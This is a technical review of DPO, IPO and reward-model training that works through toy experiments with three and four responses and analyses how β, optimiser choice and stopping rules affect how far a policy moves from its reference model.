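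Real models can reduce some of this noise's effect by pooling labels across prompts. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse DPO, IPO and SLiC together, with labels either flipped at random or drawn with a probability that depends on a reward gap. In their model, each prompt belongs to one of two clusters, and everyone prefers the same response throughout a cluster before noise is added. If the clusters are well separated and the sample is large, the trained model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly even when the noise is heavy, because single labels on thousands of prompts average out the noise as thousands of votes on the same question would. When the clusters overlap, the number of samples needed rises sharply.

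This result is reassuring about which response the model favours under all three losses. It has less bearing on β, because Im and Li count a pair as correct whenever its margin is positive, regardless of size. Their guarantee also covers only a limited number of training steps, before the loss has moved far from its initial value, so it does not extend to convergence. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B on a dataset of stated attitudes, flipped labels lowered test accuracy under all three losses.

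### Does a separate reward model help?

The older method of fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning starts from the same labels and the same logistic loss, so it ought to have the same problem. Azar and colleagues suggest that the problem is smaller in practice because developers never fit the reward model fully. When the observed frequencies are 0 or 1, the rewards that minimise the loss are infinite, but regularisation keeps the trained rewards finite. The second step then maximises a finite reward minus β times the KL divergence, so β still limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

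Suppose the only label favours a over b, and the developer stops training the reward model when the reward gap is 2, which implies an 88% preference for a. Reinforcement learning run to its optimum then gives a margin of 2/β. With a uniform reference model, the odds in favour of a are 7.4 to 1 at β = 1 and 1.2 to 1 at β = 10. DPO run to its optimum on the same label never produces b at either value of β.

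However, this protection comes entirely from underfitting. In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) give an example in which the reward model is fully fitted. They take three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and compare the first with the second a thousand times but with the third only once. The third response wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, its fitted reward is infinitely higher than that of the first, and the policy learns to produce a response whose true reward is zero, despite the thousand comparisons between the first two. Zhu and colleagues connect this to the observation that, in practice, a reward model's loss on held-out data can start to rise after one pass through the training set.

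Graded labels give more information about strength of preference than yes-or-no labels, but reward models trained on them still need regularisation. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models on labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", and learn the thresholds between grades along with the rewards. They prove that, without regularisation, the solutions are unbounded whenever some setting of the model puts every training example in its correct grade, because scaling up the rewards and thresholds together keeps lowering the loss.

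Azar and colleagues are therefore right about the mechanism, but the problem they describe comes more from how reward models are usually trained than from an inherent property of those models. A developer can stop DPO early too, but this limits both the fit to the labels and the movement of the policy. With the two-step method, the developer can control these separately by stopping the reward model's training early and still training the policy to its optimum, with β setting the distance from the reference model.

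Fisch and colleagues keep that separation without reinforcement learning. They first train an explicit reward model, then train the policy by least squares so that β times its margin matches the difference in rewards. Finite rewards therefore give a finite target. Apart from a factor of two in the target, IPO is the special case in which the reward is 1 for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. IPO is both bounded and noisy because its reward is the label itself. A trained reward model can instead assign a moderate difference to a pair whose label conflicts with those on similar pairs.

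In Fisch and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the distilled policies did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and better when the data over-represented preferences for longer or shorter summaries. This supports explicit reward models, but it is only indirect evidence about sampling. The researchers had an "oracle" reward model relabel every pair and then skewed the selection of pairs, so the experiment tests resistance to a systematic bias, not to random labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also says that explicit reward models can smooth out noisy labels.

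In theory, a reward model can use finite data better than DPO even when DPO's minimiser is finite. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) constructs a task in which the true reward depends on only a few of d features. The error of a reward model restricted to a few features grows with the number of relevant features times log d. DPO's error grows with d itself, because the change of variables from reward to policy hides the simple structure. With 5 relevant features out of 1,000, the two errors scale as roughly 35 to 1,000, ignoring constants. Here too the advantage comes from constraining the reward model, and it depends on choosing the right constraint. The paper also shows that if the reward model is too limited to express the true reward but the policy is not, DPO reaches the optimal policy with unlimited data, while the two-step method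 can miss it.

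## Toy-model experiments with three and four responses

With only three possible responses, a few lines of algebra give the policy that minimises a preference loss, which nobody can write down for every response a language model might give. A researcher can then distinguish that policy from the one a training run reaches. Azar and colleagues tested DPO and IPO only on toy models of this kind. Most of their results follow directly from the two losses, but two do not follow from the data printed in the paper.

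### How such an experiment works

The policy has one parameter θ for each response, and a softmax turns the parameters into probabilities:

π(y_i) = exp(θ_i) / Σ_j exp(θ_j).

The denominator cancels from the ratio of any two probabilities. All the calculations below assume a uniform reference model, so the margin of response i over response j is θ_i − θ_j.

The experimenter then chooses a preference table, whose entry p_ij is the probability that people prefer response i to response j, and decides how often each pair occurs. Experiments with exact preferences use the table's entries directly in the population loss. Those with sampled labels train on a list of wins and losses, which the experimenter either draws from the table or writes by hand.

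IPO has a closed-form solution. Let R_i be the sum of row i of the table, counting 1/2 for a response against itself. If all pairs among K responses have equal weight, IPO's margin of i over j is (R_i − R_j)/(Kβ). This is another form of the win-rate formula. DPO generally has no closed form, as Chen and colleagues point out, but its loss is convex in the parameters, so a numerical solver will find the minimum if one exists.

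Azar and colleagues trained their policies by gradient steps instead, as a developer would train a language model. They used three responses, a, b and c, and a fixed list of labels. They trained with the Adam optimiser, which adapts the step size for each parameter, at a learning rate of 0.01. Each run took 18,000 steps on batches of nine labels, drawn from the list with replacement. They repeated every run with ten random seeds at several values of β, and the confidence intervals were too narrow to see. This shows that the training is reproducible, but not how the results would vary with other labels, because all ten seeds used the same list.

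### Three responses with one label per pair

In the first experiment, response a beats both b and c, and b beats c. Because a never loses, DPO pushes its probability towards 1 at every β, as Azar and colleagues report.

For IPO, every label has the same target margin, t = 1/(2β), but no three parameters can meet all three targets, because the margin of a over c is the sum of the other two. If u is the margin of a over b and v the margin of b over c, the loss is

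(u − t)² + (v − t)² + (u + v − t)².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives 2u + v = 2t and u + 2v = 2t, so u = v = 2t/3 = 1/(3β). At β = 1, the probabilities of a, b and c are 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. At β = 0.1, they are 0.964, 0.034 and 0.001, so three labels are enough to make IPO nearly greedy too. Azar and colleagues correctly claim only that IPO avoids a greedy policy when regularisation is strong.

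The other possible pattern is a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c and c beats a. Azar and colleagues mention it but concentrate on the ordered case. DPO's best fit to a cycle gives all three responses equal scores, and IPO's margins are zero because the row sums are equal. Both policies therefore stay uniform at every β.

Chen and colleagues prove that the uniform policy remains DPO's solution for a symmetric preference cycle of any strength, provided the three responses are sampled equally often. But this solution can be unstable when training runs in rounds, with each round's policy becoming the next reference model and supplying some of the next round's responses. A policy that starts slightly off uniform then circles the uniform policy at any β instead of settling.

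The table gives the probabilities of a, b and c, in per cent, for these two datasets and two more discussed in the next part.

| Labels | DPO, any β | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a beats b, b beats c, a beats c | 100 / 0 / 0 | 45 / 32 / 23 | 96.4 / 3.4 / 0.1 |
| a beats b, b beats c, c beats a | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
| a beats b, b beats a | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 | 33 / 33 / 33 |
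| a beats b, b beats a, b beats c | 50 / 50 / 0 | 38 / 38 / 23 | 49.8 / 49.8 / 0.3 |

An experiment in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) serves as a control for the ordered case. It keeps the three responses and three pairs but replaces the labels with exact Bradley–Terry preferences, using strengths of 0.6 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.1 for c. People then prefer a to b two times in three, b to c three times in four and a to c six times in seven. At β = 0.00001, both DPO and IPO converged to a policy that always gives a. DPO reaches the same policy on the ordered labels, but here the cause is the tiny β, which makes the optimal policy greedy. At β = 1, DPO's minimiser is 60% a, 30% b and 10% c with exact preferences, but still 100% a with one label per pair.

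More labels do not help if the same response wins every time a pair is compared. In a toy experiment in *ShiQ* (2025), three responses have rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1, and the response with the higher reward wins in all 10,000 pairs. DPO converged to a biased solution, which the paper attributes to labels that do not follow Bradley–Terry. This is consistent with the algebra, since DPO's minimiser gives the best response all the probability, as with the three ordered labels, whereas the KL-regularised optimum for those rewards at β = 1 gives it 55%.

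### The response that nobody compared

Azar and colleagues next claim that DPO excludes a response that has never won, and that this will happen often in real data, where a small dataset covers a large space of responses. Their example is a third dataset, printed as two labels: a beats b, and b beats a. They report that DPO again ignores the reference model at every β, while IPO lowers the probability of the "unobserved action" gradually, depending on β.

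The printed labels cannot produce either result. Both losses depend only on θ_a − θ_b, so the labels favour no particular probability for c, and the gradient for θ_c is exactly zero at every step. The two labels cancel, so the minimum is at θ_a = θ_b. Training that starts from the uniform policy therefore stays there, apart from a small jitter that arises because a batch of nine cannot contain equal numbers of the two labels. The jitter barely changes the probability of c, because each batch moves θ_a and θ_b by equal amounts in opposite directions.

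DPO excludes c only if c loses at least one comparison. Suppose the list also includes a win for b over c. DPO's minimiser then gives a and b equal probability and gives c, which has no wins, zero probability at every β. IPO also gives a and b equal probability, but it sets the margin of b over c to 1/(2β), so c keeps 32% of the probability at β = 10, 23% at β = 1 and 0.3% at β = 0.1. This matches the reported pattern for both losses.

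A misprint in the list of labels is one possible explanation. The text adds that the pair of a and c is left "completely unobserved", which is an odd thing to single out if b and c were never compared either. That remark would fit the list just described. It would also fit a list of two labels, a beats b and c beats b, which produces the same probabilities with b as the excluded response. The paper's preprint (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2023) prints the same two labels as the conference version, and the conference checklist states that the source code was not provided, so neither shows whether the list contains a misprint.

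The general claim holds if "unobserved" means "compared but never preferred". In the softmax model, neither loss changes the parameter of a response that was never compared. This result depends on the toy policy having a separate parameter for each response, and it fails for even a small neural network. The recomputation also weakens the contrast between the losses. At β = 0.1, IPO cuts the probability of c from 33% to 0.3% after c loses one comparison, even though Azar and colleagues argue that, for safety, the policy should stay close to the reference model on responses with little data.

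### Four responses and ranking by row sums

The conference version adds an experiment with four responses, which the preprint does not have. In its preference table, each entry is the probability that people prefer the response in that row to the one in that column:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| Response 2 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.51 |
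| Response 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| Response 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 2.75 |

The first three responses form a cycle, and response 4 beats each of them 75% of the time. According to Azar and colleagues, IPO favours response 4 at β = 0.1, but DPO favours response 1 because response 1 wins 99% of its comparisons with response 2, which heavily skews the result.

With exact preferences and equal weight on every pair, this cannot happen. Let s_i be DPO's fitted score for response i, which is β times the log of its probability relative to the reference. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives

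Σ_j σ(s_i − s_j) = R_i for every i.

The fitted win probabilities of each response therefore add up to its row sum. Raising s_i raises all of response i's fitted win probabilities except the constant one for i against itself, so ranking the responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by row sum.

Voting theorists call the row sum the Borda count, after an eighteenth-century voting rule that scores candidates by how many rivals each voter ranks below them. Holliday and colleagues trace the agreement between Bradley–Terry and Borda rankings to a 2009 paper by Anderson and co-authors. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof of this agreement for reward models, so it also holds for the two-step method. The agreement covers only the rankings, and Holliday and colleagues show that DPO's probabilities violate two fairness conditions about adding voters that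 a standard probabilistic version of Borda satisfies.

Response 4 has by far the largest row sum. Solving the four equations numerically gives scores of −0.85, −1.37, −1.11 and 0, and hence these probabilities:

| | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, β = 1 | IPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 21% | 0.02% | 25% | 12% |
| Response 2 | 13% | under 0.01% | 22% | 4% |
| Response 3 | 16% | under 0.01% | 23% | 6% |
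| Response 4 | 50% | 99.98% | 30% | 78% |

The near-certain win of response 1 over response 2 matters much less than the paper suggests, because it adds 0.99 to the row sum, compared with 0.75 for a 75% win. The paper's explanation may be based on the ΨPO objective, which scores each response by its average log-odds. A 99% win has log-odds of 4.6, compared with 1.1 for a 75% win. That objective and the DPO loss can disagree when no Bradley–Terry scores fit the preferences, as here. But the total log-odds are 2.4 for response 1 and 3.3 for response 4, so response 4 comes first on this measure too. The order would change only if response 1 beat response 2 more than 99.6% of the time.

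With exact preferences, DPO does control the distance from the reference model in this experiment, although Azar and colleagues say it fails to. It does so because every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. At β = 10, DPO's response probabilities range only from 24% to 27%.

### What might explain the first response

Unequal pair counts are a plausible explanation, because the paper does not report how often each pair occurred. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every sampling distribution only if the preferences fit Bradley–Terry exactly, which a preference table with a cycle cannot do. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) also warns that Borda and Bradley–Terry rankings can differ when some pairs occur more often than others.

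A dataset dominated by comparisons between responses 1 and 2 would reproduce the split between DPO and IPO that the paper reports, but the imbalance would have to be large. If that pair is compared W times as often as each of the other pairs, DPO favours response 1 once W exceeds about 22. IPO still favours response 4 at any W, though the gap narrows as W grows.

If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, skewing that distribution cannot make DPO and IPO rank the responses differently. The optimality conditions that Chen and colleagues derive imply that both losses rank responses by the same weighted row sums, with each opponent weighted by its sampling probability. For example, if response 2 supplies more than 58% of the draws and the others share the rest equally, response 1 comes first under both losses.

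Sampled labels could also be part of the explanation. If response 1 never lost in a small sample, DPO would give it all the probability at every β, which would also explain the reported failure of regularisation. With one label per pair, response 1 beats all three others about 6% of the time. But when every pair has the same number of labels, DPO and IPO both rank responses by their observed row sums, so IPO would also put response 1 first. A small sample therefore explains the split between the two losses only if some pairs have more labels than others.

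Calculation rules out two other explanations. If the code had swapped the table's rows and columns, response 2 would come first. Stopping training early would not favour response 1 either, because the first gradient step from the uniform policy already raises response 4 and lowers the other three. The printed table may also differ from the one used. None of these possibilities can be confirmed without the code, so the claim that DPO favours response 1 is best set aside.

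Pair counts can distort training more when the policy is less flexible than a full softmax. In *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) give three responses rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and generate exact Bradley–Terry preferences from them. Their policy has a single parameter, with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, so it can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If comparisons between the first and third responses dominate the data, DPO fits them by increasing θ. This favours the first response over the better second one and leaves the average reward below that of the untrained policy.

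Under both DPO and IPO, the order reverses once that pair occurs more than about 3.6 times as often as each of the others. With balanced counts, both losses favour the right response. A softmax with a free parameter for each response would recover the correct DPO policy whatever the counts, since these preferences fit Bradley–Terry. Language models have many more parameters than this toy policy, but they also have vastly more possible responses, so they cannot set every response's probability independently either.

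Hu, He and Wipf found a related limitation in their own three-response model. DPO matched the KL-regularised optimum for the true reward when the policy was unconstrained. When they added the same weight-decay penalty to both objectives, the two policies moved apart, and the distance grew with the penalty.

### Is IPO better suited to sampled labels?

The minimal experiments by Azar and colleagues show that a response with no losses, or one with no wins, can drive DPO's margins to infinity at every β, while IPO's margins stay finite and shrink as β grows. The paper concludes that these experiments are sufficient to prove that IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. However, the experiments use fixed lists of labels, with no true preferences to judge the policies by, so they cannot show whether IPO's policies are better.

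Suppose Bradley–Terry holds in a population where 60% prefer a to b and 60% prefer b to c, so that 69% prefer a to c. A developer collects one label per pair. Response a wins both its comparisons in 42% of such datasets, b in 24% and c in 12%. In the other 22%, the labels form a cycle and DPO stays at the reference model. When there is a winner, DPO gives it all the probability, while IPO favours the same response but gives it a probability of 45% at β = 1.

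As with a single pair, IPO makes the same mistakes as DPO but favours the wrong response less strongly, and it also favours the right response less strongly when the labels are correct. Averaged over all possible datasets, the best response gets a probability of 49% under DPO and 37% under IPO at β = 1. A developer who cared only about that average would prefer DPO here, even though DPO always gives the worst response in 12% of datasets. The case for IPO is that it limits how far a few labels can move the model, which is a good reason to regularise. The toy experiments support this claim, which is narrower than the one in the paper.

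## How regularisation strength, training length and optimiser interact

When a response has never lost a comparison, the policy that minimises the DPO loss gives it all the probability, whatever the value of β. Reaching that policy would take an infinite margin between the winning and losing responses, so every training run stops at a finite one. The size of that margin depends on β, the length of the run and the optimiser, which is why language models trained with different values of β behave differently and why developers tune it.

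### One label under gradient descent

Take a tabular policy with two responses, a uniform reference model and a single label favouring a. The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where h = θ_a − θ_b. With very small steps, gradient descent raises θ_a at the rate βσ(−βh) and lowers θ_b at the same rate, so the margin grows at the rate

dh/dt = 2β / (1 + exp(βh)),

where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Writing m for βh turns this into (1 + exp(m)) dm = 2β² dt. Since m is zero at the start, integrating gives

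m + exp(m) = 1 + 2β²t.

The right-hand side grows without limit as training continues, so m does too, whatever the value of β. But the margin h at any particular time depends heavily on β:

| t | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 9.8 | 29 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 528 | 99 | 14.5 | 1.9 |

At t = 1,000, the policy's probability of a is 77% at β = 10 and 99.95% at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the probability of b is less than one in a trillion. A developer who looked only at these three policies would conclude that β controls the distance from the reference model, which is true for a run of this length.

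Late in training, the margin is approximately log(2β²t)/β, so training ten times as long adds only about 2.3/β. At β = 10, doubling the odds in favour of a takes about a thousand times as much training. The probability of a reaches 99% at t ≈ 50 when β is 0.1 or 1, but at t ≈ 4.5 × 10^17 when β is 10. In theory the margin still grows without limit at β = 10, but nobody will train for long enough to make it large.

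In the table, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 at t = 1,000 reduces the margin from 29 to 9.8, so the policy stays closer to the reference model even though the regularisation is weaker. This happens because the margin initially grows at rate β, so lowering β also slows its early growth. For a fixed t, the margin h is largest where βh = 2, or β ≈ 2.05/√t, which is 0.065 at t = 1,000. Below that value, lowering β makes plain gradient descent move the policy less.

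This slow divergence is a case of a general result about logistic loss. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove the result in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* for linear models on separable data, meaning that some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly. No finite weights minimise the loss on such data. Under gradient descent, the weights grow in proportion to log t while the training loss falls as 1/t. For the single label above, the theorem gives a margin that grows as log(t)/β, which matches the formula.

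The theorem also gives the direction in which the weights grow, which is the one that maximises the smallest gap between a winner and a loser for a given overall size of the weights. With the three ordered labels of Azar and colleagues (a beats b, b beats c, a beats c), this direction spaces a, b and c equally. The margins of a over b and of b over c both grow as log(t)/β, and the margin of a over c grows twice as fast. The starting point and the step size do not affect this direction, provided the steps are small enough.

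### Why Adam goes further in the same number of steps

Adam, the optimiser that Azar and colleagues and most language model developers use, keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. It divides the first average by the sum of the second's square root and a small constant ε (10^−8 by default). Multiplying every gradient by the same number therefore has almost no effect on the steps.

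With a single label and a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step raises the margin by 0.02 at every β, while the first step of plain gradient descent raises it by 0.01β. Adam therefore removes the slow start at small β and the reversal in the table. β then affects only how soon a pair's gradient fades. At a margin of 10, the gradient is still 54% of its initial size when β is 0.1, but only 0.009% when β is 1.

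Plain gradient descent slows down in proportion to the gradient as it shrinks. Adam slows down less because it divides by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, which also shrinks, though with a delay. Under the usual settings, this average can fall by at most 0.1% per step, so its square root can fall by at most 0.05%. After an initial phase, βh therefore grows linearly, by about 0.0005 per step, rather than logarithmically.

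The next table applies this calculation to Azar and colleagues' toy runs, which lasted 18,000 steps (t = 180), and gives the margin after training on a single label.

| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 12 | 5.9 | 1.05 |
| Adam (approximate) | 100 | 15 | 1.8 |

Adam goes much further at small β, but at β = 10 the probability of *a* is still only about 86%. Even this long run on one label would not show that β has no effect on the limit.

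Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, prove the general version for linear models. If the learning rate decreases slowly enough, the training loss under Adam eventually falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates. They set ε to zero because people seldom train until gradients are small enough for it to matter. They also find that Adam's limiting direction can differ from gradient descent's, because Adam limits the size of the largest weight, while gradient descent limits the sum of the squared weights. For the three ordered labels, both rules give equal spacing, so Adam changes the speed but not the direction.

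If training continues until gradients fall below ε, the advantage disappears. Adam then divides by a nearly constant number and behaves like gradient descent with a very large learning rate. Fan and Szepesvári (2026) show in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* that, for most of the learning-rate schedules they study, the number of steps before this switch grows only as a power of log(1/ε). In the example with one label and β = 1, the switch would come after roughly 30,000 steps. From then on the weights again grow logarithmically, and their direction changes extremely slowly.

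Batch size can also change the direction Adam converges to. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam, run on one example at a time, converges to the same direction as gradient descent instead of the direction full-batch Adam converges to. Claims about where "DPO with Adam" converges therefore need to specify the batch size.

Language model training repeats each label far less often. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a typical set-up for an 8-billion-parameter model: Adam, β = 0.1, a learning rate that peaks at 5 × 10^−7 and then decays, and three passes through the data. Each label is therefore used three times, compared with about 54,000 times in the three-response experiment of Azar and colleagues. Shared parameters partly make up for this, since one update to a language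 model changes the margins of many pairs. Still, the decaying learning rate ends the run wherever the margins happen to be, and β helps to determine their final values.

### IPO arrives quickly, but small β gives large gradients

For the same single label, the IPO loss is (h − 1/(2β))². The margin under gradient descent is

h = (1 − exp(−4t)) / (2β).

IPO covers 99% of the distance to its target by t = 1.15, or 115 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, so further training changes almost nothing. This time does not depend on β. In IPO, β determines the target itself, whereas in DPO with unanimous labels it affects only how fast the policy moves.

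DPO usually moves further from the reference model than IPO, which has a finite target, but a run that is too short can reverse this order. At β = 0.1 and t = 10, IPO's margin is already 5.0, while DPO's is 0.98, and DPO overtakes IPO only at t ≈ 57. Adam largely removes this reversal because it starts both losses at the same speed.

IPO's first gradient has size 1/β for each of the two parameters. At β = 0.01 that is 100, compared with 0.005 for DPO. One IPO step at a learning rate of 0.01 then raises the margin by 2, which multiplies the odds in favour of a by more than seven. A tabular policy can still train stably, because the loss has the same curvature at every β. But in a neural network a gradient is accurate only near the current parameters, so a learning rate that works at β = 1 may be far too large at β = 0.01.

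In the published version of their paper, Azar and colleagues multiply the IPO loss by β. The first gradient then has size 1 at every β and the minimiser stays the same, but the margin now takes longer to approach its target when β is small. The margin follows (1 − exp(−4βt))/(2β), so it covers 99% of the distance by t = 1.15/β, which is 115 at β = 0.01. Training can now become unstable when β is very large, because gradient descent overshoots and diverges if the learning rate exceeds 1/(2β).

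Multiplying the whole loss by β makes almost no difference with Adam, because the factor cancels in its update. It does matter for plain gradient descent, and for training code that caps the size of gradients before passing them to Adam. The toy results came from Adam, so the change would not have altered them.

### Exact and noisy gradients

With exact preferences strictly between 0 and 1, DPO has a finite target, and the question becomes how fast training approaches it. Shi, Zhou and Du (2025), in *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the answer depends on which pairs of responses training uses. They assume a tabular policy, Bradley–Terry preferences and rewards between 0 and 1. For each pair, they track the error

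δ(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) − βh(y, y′),

which is zero for every pair at the optimal policy.

If training draws both responses uniformly and uses a learning rate of 1/(β²K), where K is the number of responses, the largest error after T steps is at most 0.588^T. This is linear convergence, because the bound shrinks by a constant factor at each step. For a single label, the product of β² and the learning rate also determines how fast βh changes. Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 therefore requires a learning rate a hundred times larger to fit the preferences in the same number of gradient descent steps.

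Shi, Zhou and Du use three responses with rewards of 0, 1/3 and 1 to prove that uniform sampling cannot, in general, converge faster than linearly. The limit comes from the logistic function, whose slope is lower for pairs with a larger reward gap. The gradient from a pair is proportional to the difference between the true and predicted preference probabilities, which is roughly that slope times δ, the error in the predicted reward gap. Training therefore corrects errors more slowly for pairs with a large reward gap, and no single learning rate suits every pair.

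The remedy is to draw each pair with a frequency inversely proportional to the slope, so that the two effects cancel. With the right learning rate, the error left after each step is then proportional to the square of the error before it, which is quadratic convergence. Since the inverse slope at a reward gap x equals 2 + exp(x) + exp(−x), a mixture of two sources produces the required frequencies. The first source draws both responses uniformly. The second draws one response with a probability that rises exponentially with reward, and its opponent with a probability that falls exponentially with reward.

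The true rewards are unknown, so the practical version replaces them with β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), which depends on the current policy. This online sampler pairs responses that training has made more likely with responses that training has made less likely. It still converges quadratically, with an error of at most 0.611^(2^T − 1) after T steps. After five steps, the bound is 0.07 for uniform sampling and 0.0000002 for the online sampler.

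Most of this advantage disappears from the theory once the gradients are noisy. For a noise scale s below 1/576, Shi, Zhou and Du prove that a slightly modified version of their online sampler reduces the typical error to 14s in about log(1/s) steps. Convergence is now linear, and the noise sets a floor on the error. The condition on s is also very strict. Even with only two responses, meeting it by averaging labels would take hundreds of thousands of labels per step.

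Shi, Zhou and Du leave open whether uniform sampling with noise has a matching guarantee. Their intuition is that noise can push a margin far from zero, where the logistic function is nearly flat and the gradient is too weak to bring it back. Their modified sampler guards against this by rejecting some of the pairs whose βh exceeds 1 in absolute value.

A more basic limitation is that this theory assumes the noise is new at every step and averages to zero around the exact gradient. This assumption fits a system that collects new labels during training. In a fixed dataset, a misleading label is the same on every pass, so further passes fit it more closely instead of averaging it out. With one label per pair, the theory's finite target does not minimise the empirical loss.

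In simulations with 20 responses and β = 3, the mixed samplers converged far faster than uniform sampling when gradients were exact, until they reached the limit of floating-point precision. With sampled gradients, every method levelled off at a much higher error, and the mixed samplers still did better but by a smaller margin.

Shi, Zhou and Du then adapted the online sampler to language models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. In each of three training rounds, they used an existing reward model to score new responses. The table shows how often that reward model scored the final model's responses to test prompts higher than the reference model's.

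| Source of response pairs | Safe-RLHF | Iterative-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 73.3% | 79.0% |
| Current model | 78.3% | 83.5% |
| Current model and reference model | 78.7% | 82.1% |
| Online mixed sampler | 80.7% | 84.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from using the current model's responses instead of the reference model's. The mixed sampler adds another 2.4 points on the first dataset and 0.9 on the second, but results on the second varied by about 0.9 points across the three random seeds. The theory classifies both of the first two rows as uniform sampling, so the distinction between linear and quadratic convergence cannot explain the gain from switching to the current model's responses. These experiments also do not test single yes-or-no labels. The loss weighted the two possible labels by probabilities computed from the reward model's scores, so the language models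 trained on close to exact preferences.

### Deciding when to stop

DPO's margins keep growing on unanimous labels, so the developer has to choose when to stop training. Stopping when validation loss (the loss on held-out data) begins to rise is the usual rule in machine learning, but it is the wrong rule for DPO, as a small example shows.

Suppose that in every pair 80% of people prefer the better response. A tabular policy trains on one label per pair, and the validation set has one fresh label for each of the same pairs. Two independent labels agree 68% of the time, so the validation loss is

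0.68 log(1 + exp(−m)) + 0.32 log(1 + exp(m)).

The validation loss is lowest at m = log(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. At β = 1, gradient descent reaches this point at t = 0.94, counting only the updates to that pair. By t = 2.7, the validation loss is higher than before training. Yet the policy's average chance of giving the better response, which is what matters to users, keeps rising from 61% at the validation minimum towards 80%. The policy ranks 68% of validation labels correctly throughout, so accuracy does not reflect this improvement either.

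One advantage of this stopping rule is that it restores β's influence. The validation loss depends on the policy only through βh, so the rule always stops at βh = 0.75, where the margin is 0.75/β. Early stopping by validation loss thus limits the distance from the reference model much as IPO does. But it fits the predicted probabilities to the labels, which is a different goal from producing good responses.

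Soudry and colleagues found the same conflict in ordinary classification. They prove that if the classifier that training converges to gets even one validation example wrong, the validation loss eventually grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of training time, because the weights keep growing and make the wrong prediction more confident. In their image-recognition network, the validation loss rose from 0.52 after 50 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. They recommend monitoring the error rate rather than the loss. That works for a classifier, whose output is only a choice of class, but the size of DPO's margins affects what a language model writes.

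For language models, the validation loss is also measured on the wrong responses. Shi, Zhou and Du prove that a policy's shortfall in regularised reward is at most the average of δ over pairs with one response from the optimal policy and one from the current policy. A validation set instead contains the pairs that somebody happened to compare. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that the DPO loss can fall without improving either the win rate (how often a judge prefers the model's responses to a competitor's) or the distance from the reference model. The paper suggests that this is why some developers do well to stop after a single pass through the data, long before any sign of overfitting, or to choose among saved versions of the model by win rate.

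Over-optimisation is the opposite of the failure in the toy example. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) rejects early stopping based on validation loss as a cure, because the loss is only a loose proxy for the quality of what the model generates.

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of validation loss as a guide to choosing training settings, rather than a stopping point. The team trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on a grid of learning rates and values of β. They scored each choice by its regret, which is 0 for the best setting on the grid and 1 for the worst. Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.50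 on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. For the smallest model, this method gave the worst setting on the grid for chat.

The problem is partly that DPO losses at different values of β are not comparable. In the example with one label, the training loss at t = 1,000 is 0.05 at β = 0.1 and 0.000005 at β = 10, although the policy at β = 10 has moved much less. But even when Mahadik and colleagues compared learning rates at a fixed β, the rank correlation between low validation loss and good overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across model sizes.

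The size of the margin is no better a guide. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) warns that stopping according to the margin can select a model that looks well aligned but has lost some ability to reason. Evaluating the model's responses directly is more reliable and need not take much compute. Mahadik and colleagues found that benchmark scores after 20–30% of a run were already useful for predicting which settings would finish ahead.

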